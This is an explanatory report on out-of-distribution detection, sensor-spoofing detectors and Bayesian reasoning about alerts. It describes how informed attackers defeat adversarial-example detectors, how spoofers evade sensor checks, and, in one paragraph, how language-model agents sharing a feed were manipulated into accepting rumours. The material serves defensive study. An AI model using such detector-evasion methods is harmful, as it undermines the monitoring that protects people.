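An input can be unlike the training data because it shows a new kind of object, which researchers call a semantic shift, or because a familiar kind of object looks different, which they call a covariate shift. Suppose a drone's image classifier was trained on clear photographs of lorries but none of tents. A photograph of a tent is then a semantic shift, and the classifier has no correct label for it. A photograph of a lorry in fog is a covariate shift, and "lorry" is still the correct label.

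The aid should reject the classifier's label for the tent, because every label the classifier could give is wrong. It should generally keep the label for the lorry if the classifier is accurate enough on foggy pictures. Li and colleagues similarly argue that many users would rather have a model that copes with noisy images, or with scans from another hospital, than one that only flags them. Designers deliberately make classifiers insensitive to such changes, so a classifier's output is a poor way to detect them.

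Knowing that a camera is getting worse is still useful. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) treats this as a separate task from predicting whether each label is right, and its detector flags departures from normal operating conditions. An aid with such a detector could warn of a dirty lens while it kept counting lorries, and stop only at a level of degradation where tests had shown too many errors.

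Rejecting a label also does not mean discarding the picture. The tent is really there, and somebody may need to know about it.

### Four scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the pₖ. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced, uses the same logits:

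E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Familiar inputs should have lower (more negative) energy. The drone's classifier might produce these outputs:

| Picture | Lorry logit | Car logit | Bus logit | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 10 | 4 | 3 | 99.7% | −10.0 |
| Lorry beside a car | 9 | 9 | 2 | 50.0% | −9.7 |
| Tent | 6 | 0 | −1 | 99.7% | −6.0 |
| Shipping container | 11 | 3 | 2 | 99.95% | −11.0 |

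For the lorry, the sum is exp(10) + exp(4) + exp(3) = 22,026 + 55 + 20 = 22,101, and the energy, which is minus the natural logarithm of that sum, is −10.0. The tent's logits are all 4 lower. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the tent gets the same confidence as the lorry, but its energy is 4 higher. Liu and colleagues found a similar pair with a real classifier of animals and vehicles. It gave a familiar picture a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

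If the aid rejects pictures with a maximum softmax below 90%, it rejects only the lorry beside the car, which is a familiar scene with two right answers. If it instead rejects pictures with an energy above −8, it correctly rejects the tent but nothing else. The shipping container passes both tests because it strongly triggers the features that the classifier uses for lorries.

Energy also has weaknesses. *TriScore* (2026) reports that some classes get larger logits than others even when the evidence is no stronger, which lowers the energy of any input that resembles those classes. To correct for this, it subtracts the average logits, measured on familiar data, before calculating the energy.

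The Mahalanobis distance uses an earlier stage of the network. Just before the logits, the network describes each input with a list of numbers called features, f(x). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. The squared distance to the nearest class is

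d² = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Σ⁻¹ scales each difference by how much the features normally vary, much as a residual test scales each error by the sensor's noise. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a 5-unit difference adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second.

The fourth score is likelihood. A generative model learns the distribution of the training data without using class labels, and estimates a probability density p(x) for any input. Inputs with a low log p(x) should be unlike the training data.

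### How researchers measure the scores

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

The four drone pictures make four such pairs. Energy ranks both the lorry and the lorry beside the car as more familiar than the tent but less familiar than the container, so it gets two of the four pairs right, for an AUROC of 50%. Maximum softmax gets none right and ties on one, which counts as half, so its AUROC is 12.5%. These pictures are examples of failures, and real results are usually much better.

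The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass the check at a threshold where 95% of familiar inputs pass and 5% are falsely rejected. "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the check missed. Random guessing would give an FPR95 of 95%.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss a fair number of unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example, satellite positions have a scatter of 100 metres and a spoofer shifts them by 300. The AUROC is 98%, but 9% of the spoofed readings pass at the threshold that FPR95 uses. Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are in practice, which matters a great deal when judging an alarm.

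Liu and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, against six sets of unfamiliar images. Switching from maximum softmax to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. Lee and colleagues tested a similar classifier on photographs of house numbers. Maximum softmax missed 68% of them, and the Mahalanobis distance missed 45%. They cut the latter figure to 4% by combining distances from several layers of the network and slightly adjusting each input before scoring it.

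### When unfamiliar images get a higher likelihood

A model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, even though likelihood had seemed the most principled of the four scores. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

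Likelihood is usually reported in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each picture consists of 3,072 values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, and the typical house number had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five Glow models did not help. When Nalisnick and colleagues instead trained Glow on house numbers, the CIFAR-10 pictures did not get a higher likelihood.

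A point can have a very high probability density and still be nothing like the training data. Suppose each data point consists of 100 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all 100 numbers are zero, about 5 × 10²¹ times as high as at a typical data point. But real data almost never fall near that peak, because all 100 numbers would have to be close to zero at once.

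House numbers are closer to that centre. Their pixel values have a similar average to those of CIFAR-10 but vary 11% to 21% less, depending on the colour. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. Their mathematical argument is an approximation for a simplified version of Glow, but a direct test supports it. Making pictures greyer, which reduces their variation, raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all.

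Li and colleagues give a more basic reason why density is not enough. Whether an input is more likely to be familiar or unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds are equally common. An accurate model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, but −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar, while 2 is about seven times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar.

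A model that fits the familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues gradually degraded a density model of image features, its detection of unfamiliar inputs steadily improved. They also found that the Diffusion Transformer, a newer type of generative model, can fail badly at this task. Nalisnick and colleagues noted that other ways of scoring inputs with generative models, and training with examples of unfamiliar data, had worked better than likelihood alone.

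### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The problem persists in larger models. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, scores based on logits, including maximum softmax and energy, also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average (a measure called FPR95).

They also tested a language model that judged, with 96% accuracy, whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs from two other collections, the FPR95 was above 95% for one and above 92% for the other, about as bad as random guessing. But one of those collections, SNLI, sets the same task with the same three labels, so accepting its sentence pairs may well be right.

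Damaged images pose a different test, because the detector has to notice the damage itself. *DisCoPatch* (2025) gives results for MOODv2, a detector that uses a large pretrained vision model, on artificially damaged ImageNet pictures:

| Type of damage | AUROC, mildest | AUROC, severest | Damaged pictures that pass (FPR95), mildest | Damaged pictures that pass (FPR95), severest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
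| Fog | 70.0% | 97.0% | 82.5% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 63.2% | 93.3% | 86.3% | 26.5% |
| Motion blur | 58.7% | 85.8% | 90.2% | 48.5% |
| Brightness | 54.2% | 62.2% | 93.8% | 88.2% |

The detector caught most of the severe fog and noise but little of the mild damage. Those misses may not matter if mild damage does not affect the classifier's labels. A designer would need to compare the detection rates with the classifier's accuracy at each level of damage, since the danger lies in damage that causes errors but still passes the check.

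A failing camera also makes it harder to tell when an object is unfamiliar. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces 3.1 million high-quality images of objects photographed in free fall, tested detectors with increasing amounts of noise and found that detection generally got worse. The exception was a method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the training data, which improved under heavy noise when the unfamiliar objects were very different from the familiar ones. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses a similarly realistic set-up, in which the same kinds of damage affect both familiar and unfamiliar images. This is a fairer test for a decision aid than comparing clean familiar images with damaged unfamiliar ones, because conditions such as fog affect both.

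*TASTE* (2026) compared detectors on new kinds of objects, damaged images and deliberate attacks, and found that their performance varied substantially between datasets and types of damage. A good average score is therefore little guide to how well a detector will work with a particular camera in a particular place.

Multimodal models, which handle both images and text, have far broader training data, but unfamiliar images still cause errors. *OODBench* (2026) tested them on two-choice questions, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 87% on familiar images, 75% on one set of unfamiliar images and 59% on a harder set. Prompting one of Google's Gemini models to reason step by step raised its score on the harder set from 57% to 69%, but lowered it on the easier set from 77% to 69%. Newer models may do better. The scores measure whether the answers were right,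 so a model that answered wrongly might still have been able to flag the image as unusual.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

Some errors are unavoidable for a detector that uses only training data. Suppose a pressure gauge read 1 to 10 bar and 20 to 30 bar in the training data, and now reads 15 bar. In one plant, 15 bar might be a normal but rare value that happens to be missing from the data. In another, it might occur only when something entirely new is happening. The training data could be identical in both plants, so the detector would have to classify the reading the same way in both, and it would be wrong in one of them.

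*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) develops a general theory of this kind of problem. It defines detection as learnable if more training data bring the error as close as desired to the lowest achievable, in every situation under consideration. The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that detection is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap without restriction. This makes sense because the same input may then come from either source, and the training data do not show how often it comes from the unfamiliar one.

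Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable for models of limited complexity, including ordinary neural networks. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the result to detectors of any complexity, even with no fixed limit on the amount of training data.

Garov and Chaudhuri also show that the problem is solvable if, for example, every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance from all familiar ones. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data cover more of the familiar range. With a distance of 2 bar, it would reject the reading of 15 until the training data included a reading between 13 and 17.

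Detection is also learnable if familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap and the probability density of either changes smoothly enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

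These conditions are reasonable for detecting house numbers among pictures of animals, but much harder to justify for a decision aid, because nobody can measure in advance how far the next unprecedented event will be from the training data. A detector of this kind rejects both the rare but normal reading of 15 and the truly new one.

### Do the scores measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues think the usual methods have a deeper flaw. Logit scores measure whether the model is uncertain which label to give, and feature scores measure whether an input's features are far from those in the training data. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different source.

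Li and colleagues show that a classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs and certain about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct, and the classifier is uncertain about them even though they come from the same source as its training data. Logit scores distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifiers were also as certain about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs, and detection of the textures was no better than chance.

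Feature-based detection fails when training doesn't require the model to learn the features that distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 54%, where 50% is chance.

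To measure how much information the features contained, researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet images, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 95% on the hardest comparison. Real detectors did worse, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Selecting the most useful features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best selection for one kind of unfamiliar image made other kinds harder to detect.

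The standard remedies have similar limits:

- **Training with unfamiliar examples.** This improved detection on most tests of new objects, but it cut the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance by more than 10%.
- **Adding a class for "anything else".** Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
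- **Measuring disagreement between several versions of a model.** With enough training data, the versions agree, but unfamiliar objects do not cease to exist. In one experiment, detection got worse as the amount of familiar data grew.

Defenders of these methods can point out that a score can be useful without measuring the right quantity. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the energy method, when trained with unfamiliar examples, ideally gives the same result as a classifier trained to separate those examples from familiar data. This addresses the right question, but only for unfamiliar data that resembles the examples, as the hamsters show. Li and colleagues themselves accept that extensive pretraining on many classes generally helps.

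A stronger defence of maximum softmax is that users of a decision aid often need to know whether a label is right, rather than where the input came from. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that maximum softmax separated correct from incorrect labels fairly well, with an AUROC of 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for a harder set with 100 classes. By this standard, flagging the lorry beside the car is not a mistake, because the classifier gives no single label a high probability.

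Li and colleagues seem right that none of these scores is a general test for unfamiliar inputs. The scores are still worth using because they take little compute and can flag labels that may be wrong, as long as nobody treats a good score as proof that the input is familiar.

### Unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily false

Even a perfect OOD detector would not separate true data from false. A filter that discarded unfamiliar inputs would accept replayed sensor readings, or a spoofed satellite position that drifts slowly along a plausible route, because both would resemble the training data. It would also discard accurate readings of a gust stronger than any in the training data, or of the first real missile attack.

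Unfamiliarity is evidence that an input is false only if false inputs look unfamiliar more often than true ones do. That may hold for a broken camera, but an attacker can imitate ordinary data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) score contains no information about which case applies. Detectors trained on examples of attacks are meant to provide some of that information.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) flag is a reason to distrust the model's interpretation of the input. The decision aid should then withhold the model's label but keep the reading, so that a person or an independent sensor can check it.

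## How well do detectors trained to recognise spoofed or manipulated data work?

An engineer can train a detector on labelled examples of attacks and faults, or on normal data alone. In recent tests, both kinds of detector have scored anywhere from little better than chance to almost perfect. Most of the high scores come from tests in which nobody was trying to evade the detector.

### Two ways to train a detector

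In supervised training, every example has a label such as "normal" or "spoofed", and the model learns which patterns go with which label. It can become very good at recognising attacks like those in its examples. But if every spoofed example contains a sudden jump in position, the model may learn to detect only jumps. It will then miss a spoofer who shifts the position gradually.

*Explaining RADAR features for detecting spoofing attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Rastogi, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2022) points out that trained detectors assume spoofed data will match a pattern the model has learned and that the sensor will work in the same physical conditions as during training. Neither assumption is safe outdoors. *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft* (Romano, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports many spoofing patterns around the world, most commonly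 false circular tracks of various sizes and speeds. A detector trained only on false positions that stay still or move in a straight line may not recognise a circular track.

A normal-behaviour detector needs no examples of attacks. Its model learns to predict or reconstruct normal readings, and the detector flags readings where the model's error is large. One common model, the autoencoder, compresses the readings into fewer numbers and then tries to restore them.

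Suppose the flow through a pump is always twice its speed. The autoencoder can then compress the two readings into one number and restore a speed of 10 and a flow of 20 exactly. If the readings are 10 and 35, the closest it can get is 16 and 32, so the detector flags the readings.

Those odd readings might come from a clumsy forger or a burst pipe. If the pump is running at 10 but an attacker reports 15 and 30, the detector accepts the false readings because they would be normal for a faster pump. A normal-behaviour detector can therefore catch new kinds of attack, but only those that produce abnormal readings. Like the out-of-distribution scores, it will also flag genuine anomalies.

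### Results on recorded and simulated data

Researchers at East Texas A&M University compared eight supervised detectors using a public collection of 96 real drone flights, 54 of them under controlled spoofing (Harrison, 2026, *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*). They kept 22 whole flights for testing. The best models had already been trained on large collections of other time-series data. One of them, Chronos, used ten consecutive readings and scored 97.5% on a measure that combines the share of abnormal stretches caught with the share of alerts that were correct.

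Setting aside whole flights for testing makes this result more credible. Neighbouring readings from one flight are very similar, so randomly splitting the readings would have tested the models on near-copies of their training data. However, more than half the flights were spoofed. Spoofing is rarer in ordinary flying, so a larger share of the alerts would be wrong. The detector uses only the drone's movements, not GPS data, so it presumably can't detect spoofing until the drone starts responding to the false position. The researchers have not yet run it during a flight.

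A US project on automated driving had much less success. *Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems* (Darab and Witcher, 2023) describes how the team simulated more than 1,000 variations of 100 real driving events, adding rain and hacking effects to the sensor data. The team converted the signals into pictures and retrained an image classifier to separate ordinary sensor noise from degraded data. The classifier was right 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

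Even 70% may be too high. The team chose the validation examples at random, so variations of the same original event could appear in both training and validation. When the team played events back moment by moment, as a car would encounter them, the detector did so poorly that they stopped after 44 events.

*Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026) reports a smaller drop in accuracy for a roadside detector of "time-interference" attacks, from 100% offline to 96% online.

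A detector with a high score can also be slow to respond. *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection* (Chen, Zhou and Xue, 2026) reports a score of up to 99.7% for a drone detector when the attack added a constant error. For slowly drifting errors, it reports cutting the detection delay from 119 time steps to 39, but the drone would still be using false data for those 39 steps.

#### Attacks on a molten-sodium test loop

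A test loop at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States pumps molten sodium under conditions like those in some advanced reactors, but without radioactive material. Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, used 30 days of data from 214 of the loop's sensors and control settings. They trained four detectors on 70% of the normal data and kept 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They then altered copies of the recordings to simulate 15 kinds of attack at five strengths, and ran 300 tests in all.

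They measured the results by AUC, another name for AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Detector | What it flags | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change point detection | A sudden change in a sensor's statistics | 0.785 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | A sequence that the network reconstructs badly | 0.636 |
| Dependency violation | A break in the usual relationship between sensors | 0.621 |
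| Autoencoder | A set of readings that the network reconstructs badly | 0.580 |

The detector based on ordinary statistics did better than either neural network. SwRI, a research institute in Texas, had a similar result with simulated faults in a car's sensors. Simple limits on the size and timing of a change worked better than an autoencoder or a method that groups similar readings. The drone study suggests that neural networks do better when they are first trained on much more data.

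The hardest attack to detect gradually made readings noisier and less precise, much as ageing does. The average AUC for this attack was 0.592, not far above chance. Blakely and colleagues name coordinated attacks on several sites as the easiest to detect, with an AUC of 0.739, but their detailed results include higher AUCs for temperature spikes (0.812) and for readings that broke the laws of thermodynamics (0.903).

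Some of the attacks were too small to matter. The weakest temperature spike was at most 0.1°C and lasted 36 seconds. In the attacks that delayed readings, four of the five delays were 15 seconds or less, but the data had only one point every 30 seconds. The small size of these attacks does not fully explain the low scores, because attack strength made no meaningful difference in half the scenarios examined. In a few, stronger attacks were slightly harder to detect.

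The detectors would also need different alarm limits for everyday use. Blakely and colleagues set the autoencoder's limit so that 15% of normal training data exceeded it. With a reading every 30 seconds, that limit would cause about 430 false rejections a day.

### Did the attacker know about the detector?

In the drone, driving and nuclear studies, the false data was not adapted to evade the detector. The drone team used recorded flights, and the other two teams applied preset changes to simulated or recorded data. These tests show how well a detector catches an attacker who does not know about it or does not try to evade it.

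*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) considers a better-informed attacker. Its detector uses TimesFM, a general forecasting model from Google, to predict a plant's readings without a model of the plant. In simulations of a small power grid, it detected attacks about as well as existing methods or better. Some attacks replayed old data, and others were designed to do as much damage as possible while passing a chi-square test, an older detection method. The second kind is hard for the chi-square test to detect, but an attacker who set out to fool TimesFM might do better against the new detector.

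Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, calculate the most damage that a fully informed attacker could do. They note that an attacker can evade normal-behaviour detectors by replacing a car's true track with another plausible one. Every movement then looks normal, even if the false track is on the other side of town. They estimate that the error could reach almost 4 kilometres in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania.

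They therefore add three steps:

1. A model predicts what a working sensor should report now, based on earlier readings that the system accepted.
2. The system rejects a reading if it is outside the range that contains 99.9% of normal differences from the prediction.
3. It counts how many of the remaining readings lie at each distance from the prediction. If there are more than usual at one distance, it removes the excess.

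The third step is meant to catch informed attackers, who would put their false readings just inside the limit. Fifty working sensors would usually produce no readings there, so 40 readings just inside the limit would be an obvious sign of an attack.

Fang and colleagues simulated 50 position sensors, up to 40 of them under attack. When the attacker did not know about the checks, the first two steps did as well as an ideal system told which sensors to ignore. An attacker who knew about the checks and kept 40 readings just inside the limit raised the error to 3.8 times that of the ideal system. Adding the third step removed almost all of this extra error.

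An attacker who knew about all three steps could still increase the error somewhat. With one set of stricter limits, the worst possible attack made the error about twice that of the ideal system. Those limits also discarded good readings, so even without an attack the error was 1.8 times as large as it needed to be.

This method can cope with 40 false sensors out of 50 because it also relies on its own past estimates, whereas no voting method can tolerate half its sensors being corrupted. It therefore needs a clean start and movements that are easy to predict. The simulation provided both. The sensors gave a reading every millisecond, in which time a car at 72 km/h moves 2 centimetres, and most runs covered only 0.15 seconds. In a five-minute run under the worst attack, the error grew to more than three times its value after 0.15 seconds. Fang and colleagues consider this a slight increase,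 but a car may drive for hours, much longer than the run they tested.

### Images altered to fool a classifier

An adversarial image looks normal to a person but makes a classifier give the wrong label. Researchers first tried to build classifiers that label such images correctly. When most of those attempts failed, many turned to detecting the images instead, which seemed easier.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. Attackers who knew which detector they faced defeated all ten. In many cases, they needed to know only the detector's type and how it was trained, not its exact settings.

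Testing a detector only against attackers who are unaware of it can be misleading, as results for two of the detectors show. They caught at least 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of them. When the attacker took them into account, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger on average. On small colour photographs, the detectors did badly even when the attacker was unaware of them, and catching 70% of the altered pictures meant falsely rejecting 40% of the genuine ones.

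#### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) explains why so many detectors fail. Its argument resembles a basic fact about codes, that a code that can detect two errors can correct one. Suppose that 000 means "no" and 111 means "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can tell that there is an error, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. But the receiver can correct the error only if one digit was flipped, by choosing the nearer message.

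Now take a detector that can handle any change of up to 8 brightness levels, out of 255, in each pixel of a picture. It gives the original picture the right label. It either rejects an altered version or gives that the right label too. Tramèr shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that handles changes of up to 4 levels and always gives a label:

1. Run the detector on the picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
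2. If it rejects the picture, search all the pictures within 4 levels for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.

The search always finds a picture, because the original is within 4 levels and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's label must be right.

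This classifier would be far too slow to use because it would have to search so many pictures. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that robustness seems to be limited by data rather than by computing power. If so, a claim that a detector handles 8-level changes on 90% of pictures should be as surprising as one that a classifier handles 4-level changes on 90%. The best classifiers trained without extra data managed about 79% at the time.

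Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any that existed, although none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Later tests completely defeated many of these detectors.

The argument also works in reverse. A classifier that handles 4-level changes can become a slow detector that handles 8-level changes by rejecting any picture that has a differently labelled picture within 4 levels. Rejecting inputs therefore lets the system withstand changes twice as large, though it may also reject some unaltered pictures. The same factor of two separates detecting corrupted sensors from recovering the true state.

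Detection can still be useful, because the proof is about the worst change an attacker could find. A detector that misses that change can still be good at detecting a dirty lens.

### Are real sensors harder to fool?

Some researchers expect real attacks to be much harder than digital tests suggest, because digital tests let the attacker set every pixel exactly. A real attacker has to deceive a moving sensor from a distance, for long enough to matter, without contradicting the vehicle's other sensors.

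The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues provides a lot of support for this view. A sticker meant to fool a camera stays the same while the camera's distance and angle change. Attackers struggle to create a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar. Many attacks also have to work in consecutive frames, because tracking software ignores brief errors. If an attack works on 90% of frames, and the failures are independent, it will work on six frames in a row only 53% of the time.

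Defenders can check whether sensor data is physically plausible. A solid object should block the lidar's view of whatever is behind it, for example, and should not appear out of nowhere. *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Higgins, Jha and Wallom, 2022) simulated three sensors measuring the distance to the same object and checked each reading against the others and against the previous one. False readings stood out clearly, but the test was easy because the object was about 10 metres away and the false readings put it at 0.1 or 100 metres. The paper also notes that a leaf covering a sensor could cause a sudden change without any attack.

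Consistency checks do not stop every attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical object that both a camera and a lidar failed to detect, and an attack on lidar alone that was designed to dominate the fused result. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses to make forgery harder, but researchers have found attacks on those too. Some designers have begun to prove that a fused system will withstand certain attacks. Many methods for making models more robust still lack such a guarantee, and the survey concludes that attackers who adapt to them remain a serious problem.

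The question is hard to settle because researchers have tested so few of these attacks against a system with sensor fusion. The untested attacks may be less dangerous than they seem, but nobody has shown that fusion would stop them.

Zhang and colleagues seem right that fooling a model is often not enough to cause a crash. But an attacker may not need a reliable method, because every car that passes a sticker on a road sign is another chance for the attack to work. If the sticker has a 1% chance of fooling each car, it has a 63% chance of fooling at least one of the next hundred.

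Physical limits also do not protect a decision aid that accepts files, so the digital tests are realistic for it. Someone who sends a picture to a program that estimates flood damage can change each pixel exactly, and there may be no second sensor to check the picture against.

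## How can a real but unprecedented event be told from bad data?

A detector may show that a reading is odd or resembles a known attack, but someone still has to decide whether the cause is a genuine anomaly, a natural look-alike, a fault or deception. All four can produce the same reading, so the decision depends on how probable each one was beforehand and how well each predicts the rest of the evidence.

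### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose that after a first alert the odds of a real event are 1 to 10,000. That means one real event for every 10,000 alerts with some other cause. Bayes' rule shows how further evidence changes these odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event is real) / (chance of the evidence if it is not).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally likely whether the event is real or the data is bad has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds between the two, however impressive it looks.

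Now a second sensor confirms the alert. It confirms 95% of real events and 0.1% of false alerts, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.001 = 950. The odds that the event is real rise to 950 to 10,000, a probability of 950/10,950, or about 8.7%. The alert is still probably false, because there are 10,000 false alerts for every real event and the second sensor confirms about ten of them.

Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* examined it in software that looks for computer break-ins and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such software. The same is true here. A second sensor that confirmed every real event would raise the probability only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while one that confirmed a tenth as many false alerts would raise it to 49%.

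The second sensor's failure to confirm an alert is also evidence. The sensor misses 5% of real events and stays silent for 99.9% of false alerts, so its silence divides the odds that the event is real by about 20.

### Agreement between sensors that share a cause

The 8.7% figure assumes that nothing can mislead both sensors at once. If 1% of false alerts had a cause that affected both, such as an error in shared software, and always produced a confirmation, the second sensor would confirm about 1.1% of false alerts instead of 0.1%. The likelihood ratio would drop from 950 to 86, and the probability of a real event from 8.7% to about 0.9%.

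Adding more sensors of the same quality does not help if the shared cause reaches them as well:

| Further sensors that all confirm the alert | Probability of a real event, no shared cause | Probability if 1% of false alerts have a cause that reaches every sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 0.86% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 0.89% |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.85% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 0.60% |

In the last column, a real event eventually becomes a less likely explanation as more sensors agree. If ten sensors each independently miss 5% of real events, all ten will detect the same event only 60% of the time, whereas the shared cause always sets off all ten.

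*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect in a model of a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if innocent. In a biased line-up, the witness picks the suspect 90% of the time either way. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. After thirteen unanimous identifications, the probability of guilt is about 52%. Thirteen witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect in about one in 5,000 fair line-ups, so bias becomes the more likely explanation.

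AI agents that read the same reports have a similar problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or had their answers reviewed by a judge with access to the original material. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion, so that later agents can recognise when several reports repeat one source.

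### A spoofer who controls every sensor

A spoofer who controls both sensors can make them agree every time, while real events produce agreement only 95% of the time. Agreement is therefore not evidence that an event is real rather than spoofed in this way.

Suppose that 10,001 first alerts include one real event, one deception by a spoofer who controls every sensor, and 9,999 alerts with unrelated causes. The table shows how many of each would remain, on average, as more sensors agree:

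| Explanation | First alert | Second sensor agrees | Third sensor agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Deception | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated causes | 9,999 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a real event | 0.01% | 8% | 47% |

Confirmation almost eliminates the unrelated causes, but a real event and deception remain about equally likely, as they were at the start. Only evidence that the spoofer cannot control, or does not think to fake, can distinguish a real event from deception.

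### The Antarctic ozone hole

So far we have discussed the danger of believing a false report, but a true report can also be hard to accept, as the history of the ozone hole shows.

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the Sun. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 300 units equal a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick. Bhartia and McPeters helped process NASA's satellite data in the early 1980s. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), they recall that scientists then expected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, to reduce the world's ozone by only about 1% per decade.

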